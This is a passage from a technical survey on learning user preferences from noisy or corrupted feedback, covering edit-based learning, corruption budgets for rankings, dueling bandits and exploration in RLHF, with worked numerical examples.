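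The model does not include learning from the user's choices. If the system shows the first and fourth options every time, it learns almost nothing about whether the second is better than the first. A system that also needs to estimate utilities therefore has to show close alternatives sometimes, even though users make more mistakes with them.

### When the user edits the text

A person who edits a draft creates the alternative themselves, so the system cannot choose which two texts they compare and must instead decide what the edit means. Tucker and colleagues, who developed the first coactive learning algorithm for large language models in 2024, made no assumption about what causes a bad edit and counted its shortfall as slack. Even a simulated user who rewrote only the last five tokens (word fragments) gave the model enough information to improve.

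Their simulated user often could not improve on a good draft, and in the standard setup they skipped the update whenever this happened. They could do this because they knew the simulated user's utility. A real system has no access to its user's utility, and it may receive a harmful edit from someone who believes it is an improvement.

Misra and colleagues allow harmful edits but assume that they are less common than the reverse edits. If q(y′ | y) is the probability that the user changes y to y′, their balance equation is

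q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π∗(y′) / π∗(y)

The target distribution π∗ favors responses that need few edits while staying close to the original model. A further assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user produces the most likely response under π∗ with some minimum probability γ. Together, these assumptions imply that editing closes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the distribution of drafts and π∗.

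In the running example, the careful user who compares the proposal with one alternative can satisfy both assumptions. The target distribution is then 66.5% A, 24.5% B and 9.0% C, and γ is 0.366. Misra and colleagues measure regret against this target, so a system that matched it would have no regret by their definition. But it would still present B or C about a third of the time, and its average utility regret would be 0.212.

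The loss for a draft is the amount the user changes. This is easy to observe, but two kinds of user mistake can distort it. A user who overlooks an error makes the draft seem better than it is, and a user who always adds padding makes padded drafts seem better.

Misra and colleagues compare two main ways of training on edits. One treats the edited text as the correct answer. When γ is small, this can leave an error that more data does not remove. The other uses only the fact that the edited text is better than the draft. Its guarantee does not depend on γ, but it requires the balance equation to hold and the data to cover the relevant responses well.

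They tested both methods with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user edited the draft to meet every preference, while a "weak" user dealt with only some of them each time. After training on edits from one kind of user, all the models wrote summaries for a strong user. The average amount of editing, relative to the length of the draft, was:

| Training method | Trained on strong user's edits | Trained on weak user's edits |
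|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edit as the correct answer | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Edit as better than the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Treating weak edits as correct answers barely helped, as the theory predicts. Combining the objectives worked best for summaries. For emails, learning only that the edit was better led to less editing than combining the objectives did, slightly less after training on the strong user and much less after training on the weak one. However, the weak user's edits were incomplete, and the experiment did not test edits that deliberately made the text worse.

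Some evidence suggests that real people consider their edits improvements. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants judged their edited text closer to their personal style than the model's draft, and more usable, each by about half a standard deviation. For writing where personal style matters, 58 participants preferred editing a draft and 20 preferred writing without AI. These are people's opinions of their own work, so they do not show whether other readers would prefer the edited text.

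An edit can improve a document and still teach the model something harmful. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 medical encounters. A commercial product had drafted the notes, and clinicians had edited them. The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might add a recent test result that the model had no access to. This makes the note more accurate, but a model trained to reproduce such additions may learn to invent test results.

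The alpha-informative condition does not detect this problem, because the edit does raise the note's utility. But that utility depends on facts missing from the context x. The learner can give more weight to a feature such as "includes a recent test result" after seeing true additions, and then favor false ones in later notes.

Jeong and colleagues tested a filter that splits each revision into separate changes, then undoes those that the input does not support or that reflect only a clinician's personal preferences. Real edits were not publicly available, so they used a language model to create realistic ones from hospital records. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable. Training on the unfiltered edits brought the model's summaries closer to those written by clinicians but added more unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the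 improvement and largely avoided the unsupported additions.

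## Counting wrong answers instead of giving them probabilities

Nobody knows how likely a clinician is to add an unsupported fact to a note, or how likely it is that someone else will use a person's account for an evening. We can still bound regret if we assume a limit on the total amount of wrong feedback, called a corruption budget, without assuming anything about when or why it occurs. The slack in the perceptron bound is similar because it adds up shortfalls whatever their cause. Other algorithms learn much faster from a reliable user, but some fail after a single wrong answer.

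### Discarding what the user contradicts

With a reliable user, the system can list every hypothesis about their preferences and cross out those that an answer contradicts. For example, three options have six possible rankings, and if the user prefers A to C, only ABC, ACB and BAC remain. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, but 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the right one.

The same idea works for linear utilities. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* describes a system that keeps an ellipsoid of possible weight vectors and uses each comparison to cut it through the center. With a perfect user, d features and T comparisons, the error in the estimated direction of w∗ is at most

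2√(d − 1) · exp(2/d − T/(2d²))

For five features, this falls below 0.001 after 435 comparisons.

A single wrong answer can ruin the result. Suppose the user's ranking is ABC, but they once say that C is better than A. The system discards ABC and keeps only BCA, CAB and CBA. If the user then correctly says that A is better than B, only CAB remains, and the system presents C, the worst option, from then on.

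Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that truthful answers never remove the true hypothesis and that one false answer removes it permanently. They therefore collect answers in batches of N and keep every hypothesis that matches at least a fraction 1 − γ of the answers in each batch. This keeps the true hypothesis as long as the fraction of false answers in every batch is at most γ.

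Suppose a batch contains "A over B", "B over C" and the false answer "C over A". No ranking matches all three answers, so the strict rule would discard every ranking. With γ = 1/3, a ranking needs to match only two answers, so ABC, BCA and CAB survive. These include the true ranking, ABC, but the batch has eliminated only three of the six possible rankings.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using batches of ten and a computer program as the user. In a walking task, planning with the true reward function scored 473. Their method scored 459 with no false answers and 417 when 30% were false. Under the same conditions, a baseline built on an earlier method, PEBBLE, scored 444 and 277. When 20% of answers were false, setting γ to zero hurt performance considerably, but setting it to 30% made little difference.

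Even if the average error rate is 20%, individual batches can exceed a 20% limit. If errors are independent, 32% of batches of ten contain more than two errors, and the true hypothesis survives ten batches about 2% of the time. A nearly correct hypothesis may survive and work just as well, but the guarantee no longer applies. With batches of 100 and a limit of γ = 30%, fewer than 1% of batches exceed the limit.

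### Correcting a proposed ranking

*Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) lowers the weight of contradicted hypotheses instead of discarding them. The system proposes a complete ranking of n items, and the user either confirms it or points to a pair in the wrong order, such as a sushi restaurant listed above a falafel restaurant they like much more. Confirmations are always true, but up to k of the corrections may be false, and the system is not given k.

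A standard method called weighted majority starts by giving every ranking a weight of 1. For each pair, it predicts the order supported by more of the weight. After a correction, it halves the weight of every ranking that agreed with the prediction. Those rankings held at least half of the total, so each correction leaves at most 3/4 of the total weight. The true ranking loses weight only when a correction is false. After T corrections, therefore,

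2⁻ᵏ ≤ n! · (3/4)ᵀ

For ten items, T can be at most 52.5 + 2.4k, so each false correction costs only a few extra rounds.

But the predictions may not form a ranking. If ABC, BCA and CAB have equal weight and the other rankings have almost none, about two thirds of the weight is on rankings with A above B, two thirds on rankings with B above C, and two thirds on rankings with C above A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three.

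Alon and colleagues avoid the cycle by averaging positions. They give each item a position between 0 and 1 and rank the items by position. The possible positions of n items fill an n-dimensional cube, and each of the n! rankings occupies an equal share of its volume. A correction such as "A before C" cuts the cube in two. If all corrections are true, the system can keep only the side that agrees with each correction and propose the ranking given by the centroid, the average of the remaining points.

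Suppose the true ranking is ABC and the system first proposes CBA. The user says that A should come before C. The remaining points have average positions of 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 2/3 for C, so the next proposal is ABC.

This is fast because, by Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or 36.8%, on each side. The centroid always lies on the side the user rejects, so every correction removes at least that share. For ten items, the system needs at most 32 true corrections.

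To allow for false corrections, the algorithm has to reduce weights gradually. Halving the weight on the rejected side would create a sudden step at the cut, and the theorem does not cover such uneven weights. It does cover log-concave weights, meaning those whose logarithm is a concave function. Alon and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of each point by

exp(−max(0, 1 + s · n · z))

Here z is the distance between the two items as the point places them, positive if the point puts them in the order the user rejected and negative otherwise. The constant s sets how steep the change is. Every point on the rejected side loses at least 63% of its weight. A point on the other side loses weight only if it places the two items within 1/(sn) of each other. This update keeps the weights log-concave, so the centroid still works.

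The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the region belonging to the true ranking:

- Each correction, true or false, leaves at most 76.7% of the total weight, by Grünbaum's theorem.
- A true correction lowers the logarithm of the true region's weight by at most 1/s on average, because few points in that region place two items very close together.
- A false correction can lower it by up to 1 + sn, because the penalty grows with the distance between the items.

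The region can never weigh more than the total, which gives

(0.265 − 1/s) · T ≤ ln(n!) + k · (1 + sn)

The number of corrections is therefore of order n log n + nk. With ten items and s = 8, it is at most 108 + 580k. The best constants are unknown, but the order of growth is optimal.

### Why each false correction costs order n

The n log n term is the usual number of comparisons needed for sorting, even with a truthful user. The nk term comes from the Condorcet cycle. Suppose the true ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB. Each of these agrees with all but one step of the cycle "A before B, B before C, C before A".

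Any list the system proposes breaks at least one step, and the user points to it. If the list puts B before A, the user answers "A before B". This answer is true for ABC and CAB and false only for BCA, so it counts as a wrong answer only against BCA, which remains possible until the user has given this answer k + 1 times. With n items, the same construction has n candidates, and ruling out all but one takes at least (n − 1)(k + 1) corrections.

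If the system could propose the cycle, the user would have to reject one of its steps. Rejecting "A before B" is true only for BCA, so that answer would count as false for every other candidate. This is why each false correction adds only a constant to the bound for weighted majority, but a term of order n for a system that must show a real list.

Fewer corrections are needed when utilities are linear in a small number d of features. Majorities with more than 1 − 1/(d + 1) of the weight then cannot form a cycle, so the system can follow them and order the remaining pairs in any consistent way. The number of corrections is of order d² log n + dk. With 10,000 restaurants and ten features, the proof allows about 15 extra corrections for each false one, instead of on the order of 10,000. But the algorithm is impractical because it keeps a weight for every possible ranking, so the result concerns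 only how much feedback is needed.

A limit on corrections also limits regret. If the system presents the top item of its proposed ranking and keeps the ranking once the user confirms it, cumulative regret is at most the number of corrections times the largest utility gap. This bound can be a large overestimate, because swapping two nearly equal items counts as much as putting the worst item first.

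### Choices from changing sets of options

In online inverse linear optimization, the user chooses from a set of options that changes every round. The proof of logarithmic regret bounds the square of each gain g by B · g, where B is the largest possible gain or loss. This bound fails when g is negative, so the proof requires that the user never choose anything worse than the proposal.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* repairs this step by using the answer's shortfall from the best option. If an answer is worse than the proposal by some amount, it must be worse than the best option by at least that amount. For any gain, positive or negative, this gives

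g² ≤ B · g + 2B · (shortfall of the answer)

The extra term sums to 2B times the user's total shortfall D over all rounds, and this sum produces the √D term in the paper's regret bound. The algorithm, MetaGrad, does not need D as an input, because it runs about log T copies of a basic learner with different step sizes and combines their estimates.

That bound measures regret against the user's own choices, so regret against the best options is higher by D. With ten features, and leaving out constant factors, the newer bound from Sakaue, of order √d + d^(1/4) · √D, gives:

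| User's total shortfall D | Regret against the user's choices | Regret against the best options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 100 | 21 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 1,059 |

When D is large, nearly all the regret against the best options comes from the user's own mistakes. A better algorithm can reduce the rest, but this proof method always adds D in full.

Another approach counts wrong choices regardless of how much utility they lose. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) proves a regret bound of order (C + 1) · d log d when C of the user's choices are wrong. The bound applies to M-convex sets of options, which include choosing a fixed number of items from a list. The algorithm does not need C as an input. It detects wrong choices by monitoring directed graphs built from the feedback. C wrong choices leave at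 most C + 1 stretches without errors, so the bound grows as if the algorithm restarted after each wrong choice.

The better measure depends on the user. Someone who makes 1,000 choices that are each 0.001 worse than the best has D = 1 and C = 1,000. Someone who makes a single choice that is worse by 1 also has D = 1, but C = 1. Similarly, a small total regret does not limit the number of imperfect proposals, because the system's mistakes can each be tiny. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes under a uniform-margin assumption, which rules out near-ties.

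### Budgets for comparisons

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, combine a corruption budget with a probability model. The system shows two options, a and b, and the user picks a with probability

P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b) + c)

The function σ turns a utility gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and c is the amount by which the user misjudges the gap. At temperature 1 with c = 0, the user in the running example picks A over B 62.2% of the time. If c = −0.5, the user picks each option half the time, and if c = −1, the user picks B 62.2% of the time.

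The budget C limits the total size of these misjudgments over all rounds. Ordinary random errors don't count toward it, because σ already accounts for them.

Cheng and colleagues prove that regret can be at least of order d · max(√T, C), even if the system knows the budget. They measure regret by how often the best option would beat the options shown, but the reason for this lower bound is easier to see using utility. Suppose an option is a number a between −β and β, and its utility is θa − a²/2. The user's θ is either β or −β, so the best option is at one end of the range.

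If the user's misjudgments cancel the θ term, their answers are the same in both cases and the system learns nothing about θ. Its average regret over the two cases is then at least β²/2 per round. The user needs to misjudge each gap by at most 2β². With β = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, misjudgments within a budget of 800 are therefore enough to cause an average regret of at least 200. The regret is proportional to the budget because a misjudgment of a given size can hide a utility difference of similar size.

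A budget of up to about √T misjudgments, or 100 over 10,000 rounds, does not change the order of growth of regret, because regret of order d√T is unavoidable in this setting even without misjudgments.

### Users who become more accurate

People often judge options better after trying more of them. Cheng and colleagues model this by assuming that the misjudgment in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.5 and the constant is 1, the largest possible misjudgment is 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000, and the largest possible total after 10,000 rounds is about 200. In general, the budget for total misjudgment over T rounds is of order T^ρ.

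The lower bound still holds for such a user, even though their errors are much more restricted than arbitrary ones. For ρ above 0.5, average regret cannot fall faster than T^(ρ−1), the rate at which the user's misjudgments shrink.

The algorithm RoSMID achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when utility is strongly concave. In each round, it compares its current option with one in a random direction and moves based on the user's choice. The step size is proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ), so it takes smaller steps when the user improves slowly. In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for every tested ρ with 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1.

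This step size requires the designer to know ρ. A designer who doesn't know ρ has to trade low regret with an accurate user against tolerance for more misjudgments. One setting keeps regret near √T with an accurate user and still guarantees sublinear regret for budgets that grow more slowly than T^(3/4). Smaller steps can raise that limit to T^(7/8), but regret can then be of order T^(3/4) even if the user makes no misjudgments.

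Time alone may not make a user more accurate. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* assumes that people learn only from what they have consumed, so they remain poor judges of unfamiliar items. A user who wrongly rejects the best item never tries it, so they keep rejecting it and may never correct the mistake if the system stops showing it.

The paper adapts the ellipsoid method to this user. Some answers may be wrong, so the system has to determine when an answer is reliable enough to shrink the set of possible weights. Regret is of order d² · T^ρ, up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is at least 0.5 and is higher if the user learns more slowly. At ρ = 1, the user's estimates may never converge, and regret is linear in T. The lower bound of Cheng and colleagues shows that, in general, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly with T.

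### When the error rate stays constant

A budget is much less useful if the user never improves. Someone who gives a wrong answer 20% of the time gives about 200 wrong answers in 1,000 rounds and 2,000 in 10,000. The budget has to grow in proportion to T, and so do the bounds:

| Result | What the budget counts | Cost of the budget | With a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues | False corrections, k | Order nk more corrections | The system may never find the ranking |
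| Oki and Sakaue | Wrong choices, C | Order C · d log d | Linear bound |
| Sakaue | Utility lost by choices, D | D, plus order d^(1/4) · √D | Linear bound against the best options |
| Cheng and colleagues | Misjudged utility, C | Order dC | Linear bound if the misjudgments do not shrink |

The failure can occur at error rates well below 50%. In the Condorcet construction with ten items, finding the true ranking takes at least 9(k + 1) corrections. A user who makes one false correction in every nine, at the worst possible moments, can therefore keep the system uncertain forever.

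Independent errors are much easier to handle because they aren't timed to do the most harm. Sakaue shows this for contextual search, in which the system predicts a number, such as the most a user would pay for a product with d known features. The user says only whether the prediction was too high or too low, and each answer is independently wrong with probability p < 1/2.

Let S be the total size of the prediction errors. Correct answers push the estimate toward the truth and wrong ones push it away, so the expected net push is (1 − 2p) · E[S]. The wrong answers account for p · E[S] of the push in the wrong direction. Sakaue's general bound then implies, for some constant K,

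(1 − 2p) · E[S] ≤ K · [√d + d^(1/4) · √(p · E[S])]

The left side grows in proportion to E[S], while the right side grows only with its square root, so the inequality can hold only if E[S] is at most of order √d/(1 − 2p)², however many rounds there are. This limit is 2.8 times as high at an error rate of 20% as it is for a perfectly reliable user, and 25 times as high at 40%.

A probability model is therefore the better choice when errors are frequent but roughly independent, and right answers are more common than wrong ones. The model need not be exact. Contextual search requires only that the error rate be constant and below 1/2, and the system does not have to know the rate. Bounded-noise models require only an upper limit on the rate.

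A budget of wrong answers is better than an error probability for rare errors with no predictable pattern. Suppose someone else uses the account for 50 consecutive rounds out of 10,000 and answers every question wrongly, so that the overall error rate is 0.5%. A guarantee that allows for 50 wrong answers would cover this run. A guarantee based on independent errors at a 0.5% rate would not, because 50 wrong answers in a row are practically impossible under that model.

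## Estimating utilities from random rankings while acting on them

When a user's errors are independent, a system that counts the user's answers can become more reliable than the user. Suppose a Plackett–Luce user returns A, B or C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whatever the system presents. The preference perceptron presents each answer at the same rate as the user returns it, so its regret stays at 0.212 per round. Now suppose the system instead presents the answer that the user has returned most often so far. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent results strays far from its expected value. By this inequality, the probability that the user has returned B at least as often as A after n answers is at most exp(−0.088n), and the probability for C is at most exp(−0.165n). The total regret from these mistakes is therefore at most 12, however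 long the system runs, while the perceptron's is about 2,120 after 10,000 rounds.

Counting is enough here because this user considers all three answers every time. A user who sees only two answers reveals nothing about the third, so the system also has to decide which answers to show.

### How many comparisons are enough

In a direct comparison, the user picks A over B with probability 0.731. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that A fails to win a majority of n comparisons is at most

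exp(−2n · (0.731 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.107n)

This falls below 5% at n = 29. The inequality is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 11 comparisons are enough.

If B's utility were 0.99, the same inequality would require about 60,000 comparisons, but confusing B with A would reduce utility by only 0.01 per round. This trade-off explains why regret bounds so often contain √T. Leaving out constants, detecting a utility gap Δ at temperature τ takes τ²/Δ² comparisons. If the system loses about Δ in each comparison, it loses τ²/Δ in total. Over T rounds, it can lose at most ΔT. The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, which happens at Δ = τ/√T and gives a loss of τ√T.

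### The most likely utilities

With features, the system can pool comparisons of different options. Let zₜ = φ(aₜ) − φ(bₜ) be the difference between the features of the two options in round t, and let oₜ be 1 if the user picks aₜ and 0 otherwise. Since answers reveal only the ratio of utility to temperature, we set the temperature to 1 while estimating. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the probability of all the answers is

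ℓ(w) = Σₜ [oₜ ln σ(w · zₜ) + (1 − oₜ) ln(1 − σ(w · zₜ))]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes this as large as possible. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative simplifies, and setting it to zero gives

Σₜ [oₜ − σ(w · zₜ)] · zₜ = 0

For each feature, the predicted wins must match the observed wins. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted win rate is 73%, and at temperature 0.5 the estimated utility gap is 0.5 · ln(73/27) = 0.497, compared with a true gap of 0.5.

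The same calculation works for Plackett–Luce rankings, which are built by repeatedly choosing from the remaining options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses this model for people who rank K responses to a prompt. For each choice, the derivative contains the features of the chosen option minus the average features of the available options, weighted by their predicted probabilities. At the estimate, these differences add up to zero over all the choices.

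Unlike the perceptron, which moves by a full step after every correction, this method subtracts a prediction. When the weights are right, a win for A over B raises their score difference by 0.269 and a loss lowers it by 0.731. Since A wins 73.1% of the time, these changes cancel on average and the estimate settles.

Early estimates can be extreme. A wins its first three comparisons against B 39% of the time, and the likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, without reaching a maximum. Algorithms therefore restrict the weights to a bounded region or start with random comparisons.

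### A confidence set around the estimate

The system also needs a bound on the error in its estimate. After 100 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true win rate within 13.6 percentage points of the observed one with 95% confidence. For 73 wins, that means a win rate between 59.4% and 86.6%, and a utility gap between 0.19 and 0.93. The interval for the utility gap extends further above the estimate of 0.497 than below it because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows.

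Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, use a version that covers every pair of options at once. Their models include Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. The matrix M adds up zₜzₜᵀ over past comparisons and so records which directions in feature space the system has explored. For two options whose features differ by z, the true and estimated utility gaps differ by at most

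r = c · √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with c = √(d ln(T/d) + 2 ln T) / (2μ)

with high probability. Here d is the number of features and μ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns gaps into win rates, taken over the gaps that could occur. If the system has compared only A and B, n times, then r is c/√n for that pair. It has no limit for a pair that includes C.

### Choosing the opponent that could still win

An optimistic algorithm evaluates an uncertain option at the high end of its plausible utilities. CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, adds small random perturbations to the estimated utilities and picks the option with the highest result first. It then picks the option most likely to beat the first if every uncertainty is resolved in that second option's favor.

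Suppose the current estimates for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the system has rarely shown C:

| Opponent for A | Estimated lead over A | Uncertainty r | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The system shows A and C, although C looks worst. If C loses and its uncertainty drops below 0.8, no opponent has a positive best case. The rule then pairs A with itself, which is equivalent to showing A alone.

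### From estimation error to regret

The proof is easiest to follow without the perturbations, and Bengs and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even if these are arbitrarily small. Below, a is the first option, b is the second, y∗ is the best, and Û is estimated utility. We assume that all the true gaps lie within their confidence limits.

**The uncertainty limits the regret.** The rule chose b because it had the highest best case against a, so y∗ cannot have a higher one. Hence

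U(y∗) − U(a) ≤ Û(y∗) − Û(a) + r(y∗, a) ≤ Û(b) − Û(a) + r(a, b)

Since a has the highest estimate, Û(b) − Û(a) is zero or negative, and the regret of a is at most r(a, b). The true gap between a and b is at most Û(a) − Û(b) + r(a, b). Adding this to the earlier bound on the regret of a cancels the estimates, so the regret of b is at most 2r(a, b). The mean regret of the pair is therefore at most 1.5 · r(a, b). If the pair's mean regret is high, the uncertainty r(a, b) must be large, and the system will learn a lot from the user's answer.

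**Total uncertainty grows more slowly than T.** Let sₜ be √(zₜᵀM⁻¹zₜ) in round t, just before the system adds the new comparison to M. Adding it multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + sₜ². If no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant cannot exceed (4T/d)ᵈ, so the sum of all the sₜ² is of order d log T. With a single feature, for example, sₜ² is about 1/t, and the sum is about ln T. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the sₜ is at most √(T Σsₜ²), which is of order √(dT log T).

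The confidence limits fail with probability of order 1/T, so even if the system then makes the worst choice in all T rounds, these failures add only a constant to expected regret. The initial random comparisons add an amount that grows with log T.

Multiplying the sum of the sₜ by 1.5c gives expected cumulative regret of order d√T · log T, so average regret goes to zero. No slack term remains, even though the user never becomes more accurate. However, CoLSTIM requires the curve that links gaps to win rates to be known, which is a stronger assumption than the perceptron's bound needs, since that bound holds without a model of the user's errors.

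The order of growth is close to the best possible. Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(dT), even for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. In their hard case, each weight is so small that reversing its sign barely changes the user's answers, so T comparisons are too few to detect the reversal. With n options, a more complicated version of their algorithm achieves regret of order √(dT log n), up to further logarithmic factors.

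The constants in the bound are so large that, for a Bradley–Terry user and ten features, its main term stays above the largest possible regret until T reaches tens of millions. The algorithm does much better than the bound in practice. In simulations with 50 options and ten features, Bengs and colleagues used far narrower confidence limits than the theorem requires, and CoLSTIM had lower regret than all four alternatives. One alternative, which always showed the most uncertain pair, did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random.

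### When answers are almost certain

The factor 1/μ can make the bound enormous. Under Bradley–Terry, it grows exponentially with the largest utility gap divided by the temperature:

| Gap ÷ temperature | Better option wins | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

A nearly perfect user is harder to learn from than a noisier one, because their choices quickly reveal the order of two options but almost nothing about the size of the gap. Suppose two good answers have utilities 10 and 9 temperatures above a poor one. Against the poor answer, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 8,100, so it would take many thousands of questions to tell them apart this way. If the two good answers are compared directly, the better one wins 73.1% of the time, and 29 questions are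 enough.

The problem matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. In online RLHF, people judge new responses as training proceeds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the utility range R_max. This range is typically large for questions with one correct answer, since people almost always prefer that answer to a wrong one.

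The SE-POPO algorithm improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the model in training and the other from a fixed opponent. The algorithm is designed to keep a low preference regret, which measures how much less often the model beats this opponent than the best responses would. Against a weak opponent, low preference regret guarantees only a moderate improvement. But the improved model becomes the next opponent, and after about R_max stages the opponent is strong enough that small differences in quality show up in the win rate. If win rates are linear in known features, reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of d · R_max⁷/ε² samples, up to logarithms.

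This removes the exponential, but ignoring constants, R⁷ is still larger than exp(R) when R is between about 1.2 and 21. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO scored 40.1 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 38.2 for an earlier exploration method and 36.1 for training without an exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues also tested which model should supply the second response in each comparison. Between the second and third training rounds, the win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when the current model generated both responses, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when the original model generated one of them.

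Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also bound preference regret, and give a larger bonus to responses unlike those in past comparisons. In their theory, the bonus still contains a factor of up to 4 · exp(S), where S is the maximum length of the weight vector, so their practical version sets the bonus size from the data. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that earlier optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose the responses to compare. Its own method targets the utility differences that matter most for improving the model. Its regret bound is polynomial in the utility range but grows faster than √T, at order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) for a positive parameter β.

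Part of the exponential factor comes from loose analysis, which ignores that answers are less random where the curve is flat. If the better option wins with probability p, the observed win rate over n comparisons has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the slope gives an error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)) in the estimated gap. At a gap of ten temperatures, the factor is then 148 instead of 22,028. An algorithm that mostly compares good options with each other rarely faces even that factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues account for such local effects with a new measure of how hard the utilities are to learn. Their regret bound avoids the bad dependence on the flattest part of the curve, and they conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct observations of utility.

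This difficulty does not arise if win rates rise linearly with the gap. For that case, *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows that any algorithm for comparisons yields an algorithm for numerical scores with exactly twice the regret. The known lower bounds for scores therefore apply to comparisons too, and the paper's algorithm matches the best known rate up to logarithmic factors.

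### Exploration without a bonus

Many RLHF systems do not add an exploration bonus, and recent theory explains why this can work. Training usually penalizes moving away from the original model, and a larger parameter η makes the penalty weaker. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(η · utility) and rescales. Every response that the original model could give keeps a positive probability, so the system keeps trying all of them.

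*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the regret of a system that simply follows its current estimate can grow only logarithmically with T, if the utilities are not too complex. Its bound contains the eluder dimension, which measures how long new options can keep surprising a learner. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) replaces this with another logarithm. Both bounds keep a factor of η · exp(2η), and both measure regret against the penalized ideal. In the running example, with an original model that gives A, B and C equal chances, that ideal still has utility regret:

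| η | Ideal shares of A, B and C | Utility regret of the ideal | exp(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 0.340 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.212 | 55 |
| 5 | 91.8%, 7.5%, 0.6% | 0.044 | 22,026 |

A weaker penalty brings the ideal closer to always presenting A, but it makes the guarantee much worse.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which total regret stays below a fixed limit for every T. Under these conditions, regret is either zero or above some minimum, so an accurate enough estimate leads to no mistakes. As in the counting example at the start, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of answers, so the expected losses have a finite sum.

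### What a full ranking adds

A user who ranks ten options gives the system 45 pairwise results, compared with nine from a user who only names a favorite. Alovisetti and colleagues work out how much this difference matters for learning a ranking. They call a ranking ε-accurate if every pair it puts in the wrong order has utilities less than ε apart, so presenting its top item has a regret below ε.

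If the noise variance is at most V, learning from full rankings takes on the order of V/ε² answers. Learning from favorites alone takes on the order of V/(P · ε²), where P is the probability that the user names the least popular option as the favorite. Both rates are the best possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. The factor 1/P can be very large. For example, with ten options whose utilities are spaced 0.5 apart and a temperature of 0.5, the user names the worst option about once in 12,800 answers.

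The order of the worst options, however, hardly affects regret. In the running example, the user names A or B as the favorite in 91% of answers, and 73.1% of those name A. Full rankings compare A and B every time, and A wins at the same rate. Compared with learning from full rankings, learning from favorites therefore takes only about 10% more answers to separate A from B, but three times as many to separate B from C, because the user names B or C in only a third of answers.

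An apparent conflict with earlier work comes from how error is measured. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) found that, under Plackett–Luce, learning from the winners of larger sets is no faster than learning from pairs. But Alovisetti and colleagues object that its guarantee for full rankings measures errors in exp(u) instead of the utility u. Two options with very low utilities both have an exp(u) close to zero, so the system can put them in the wrong order and still meet the guarantee.

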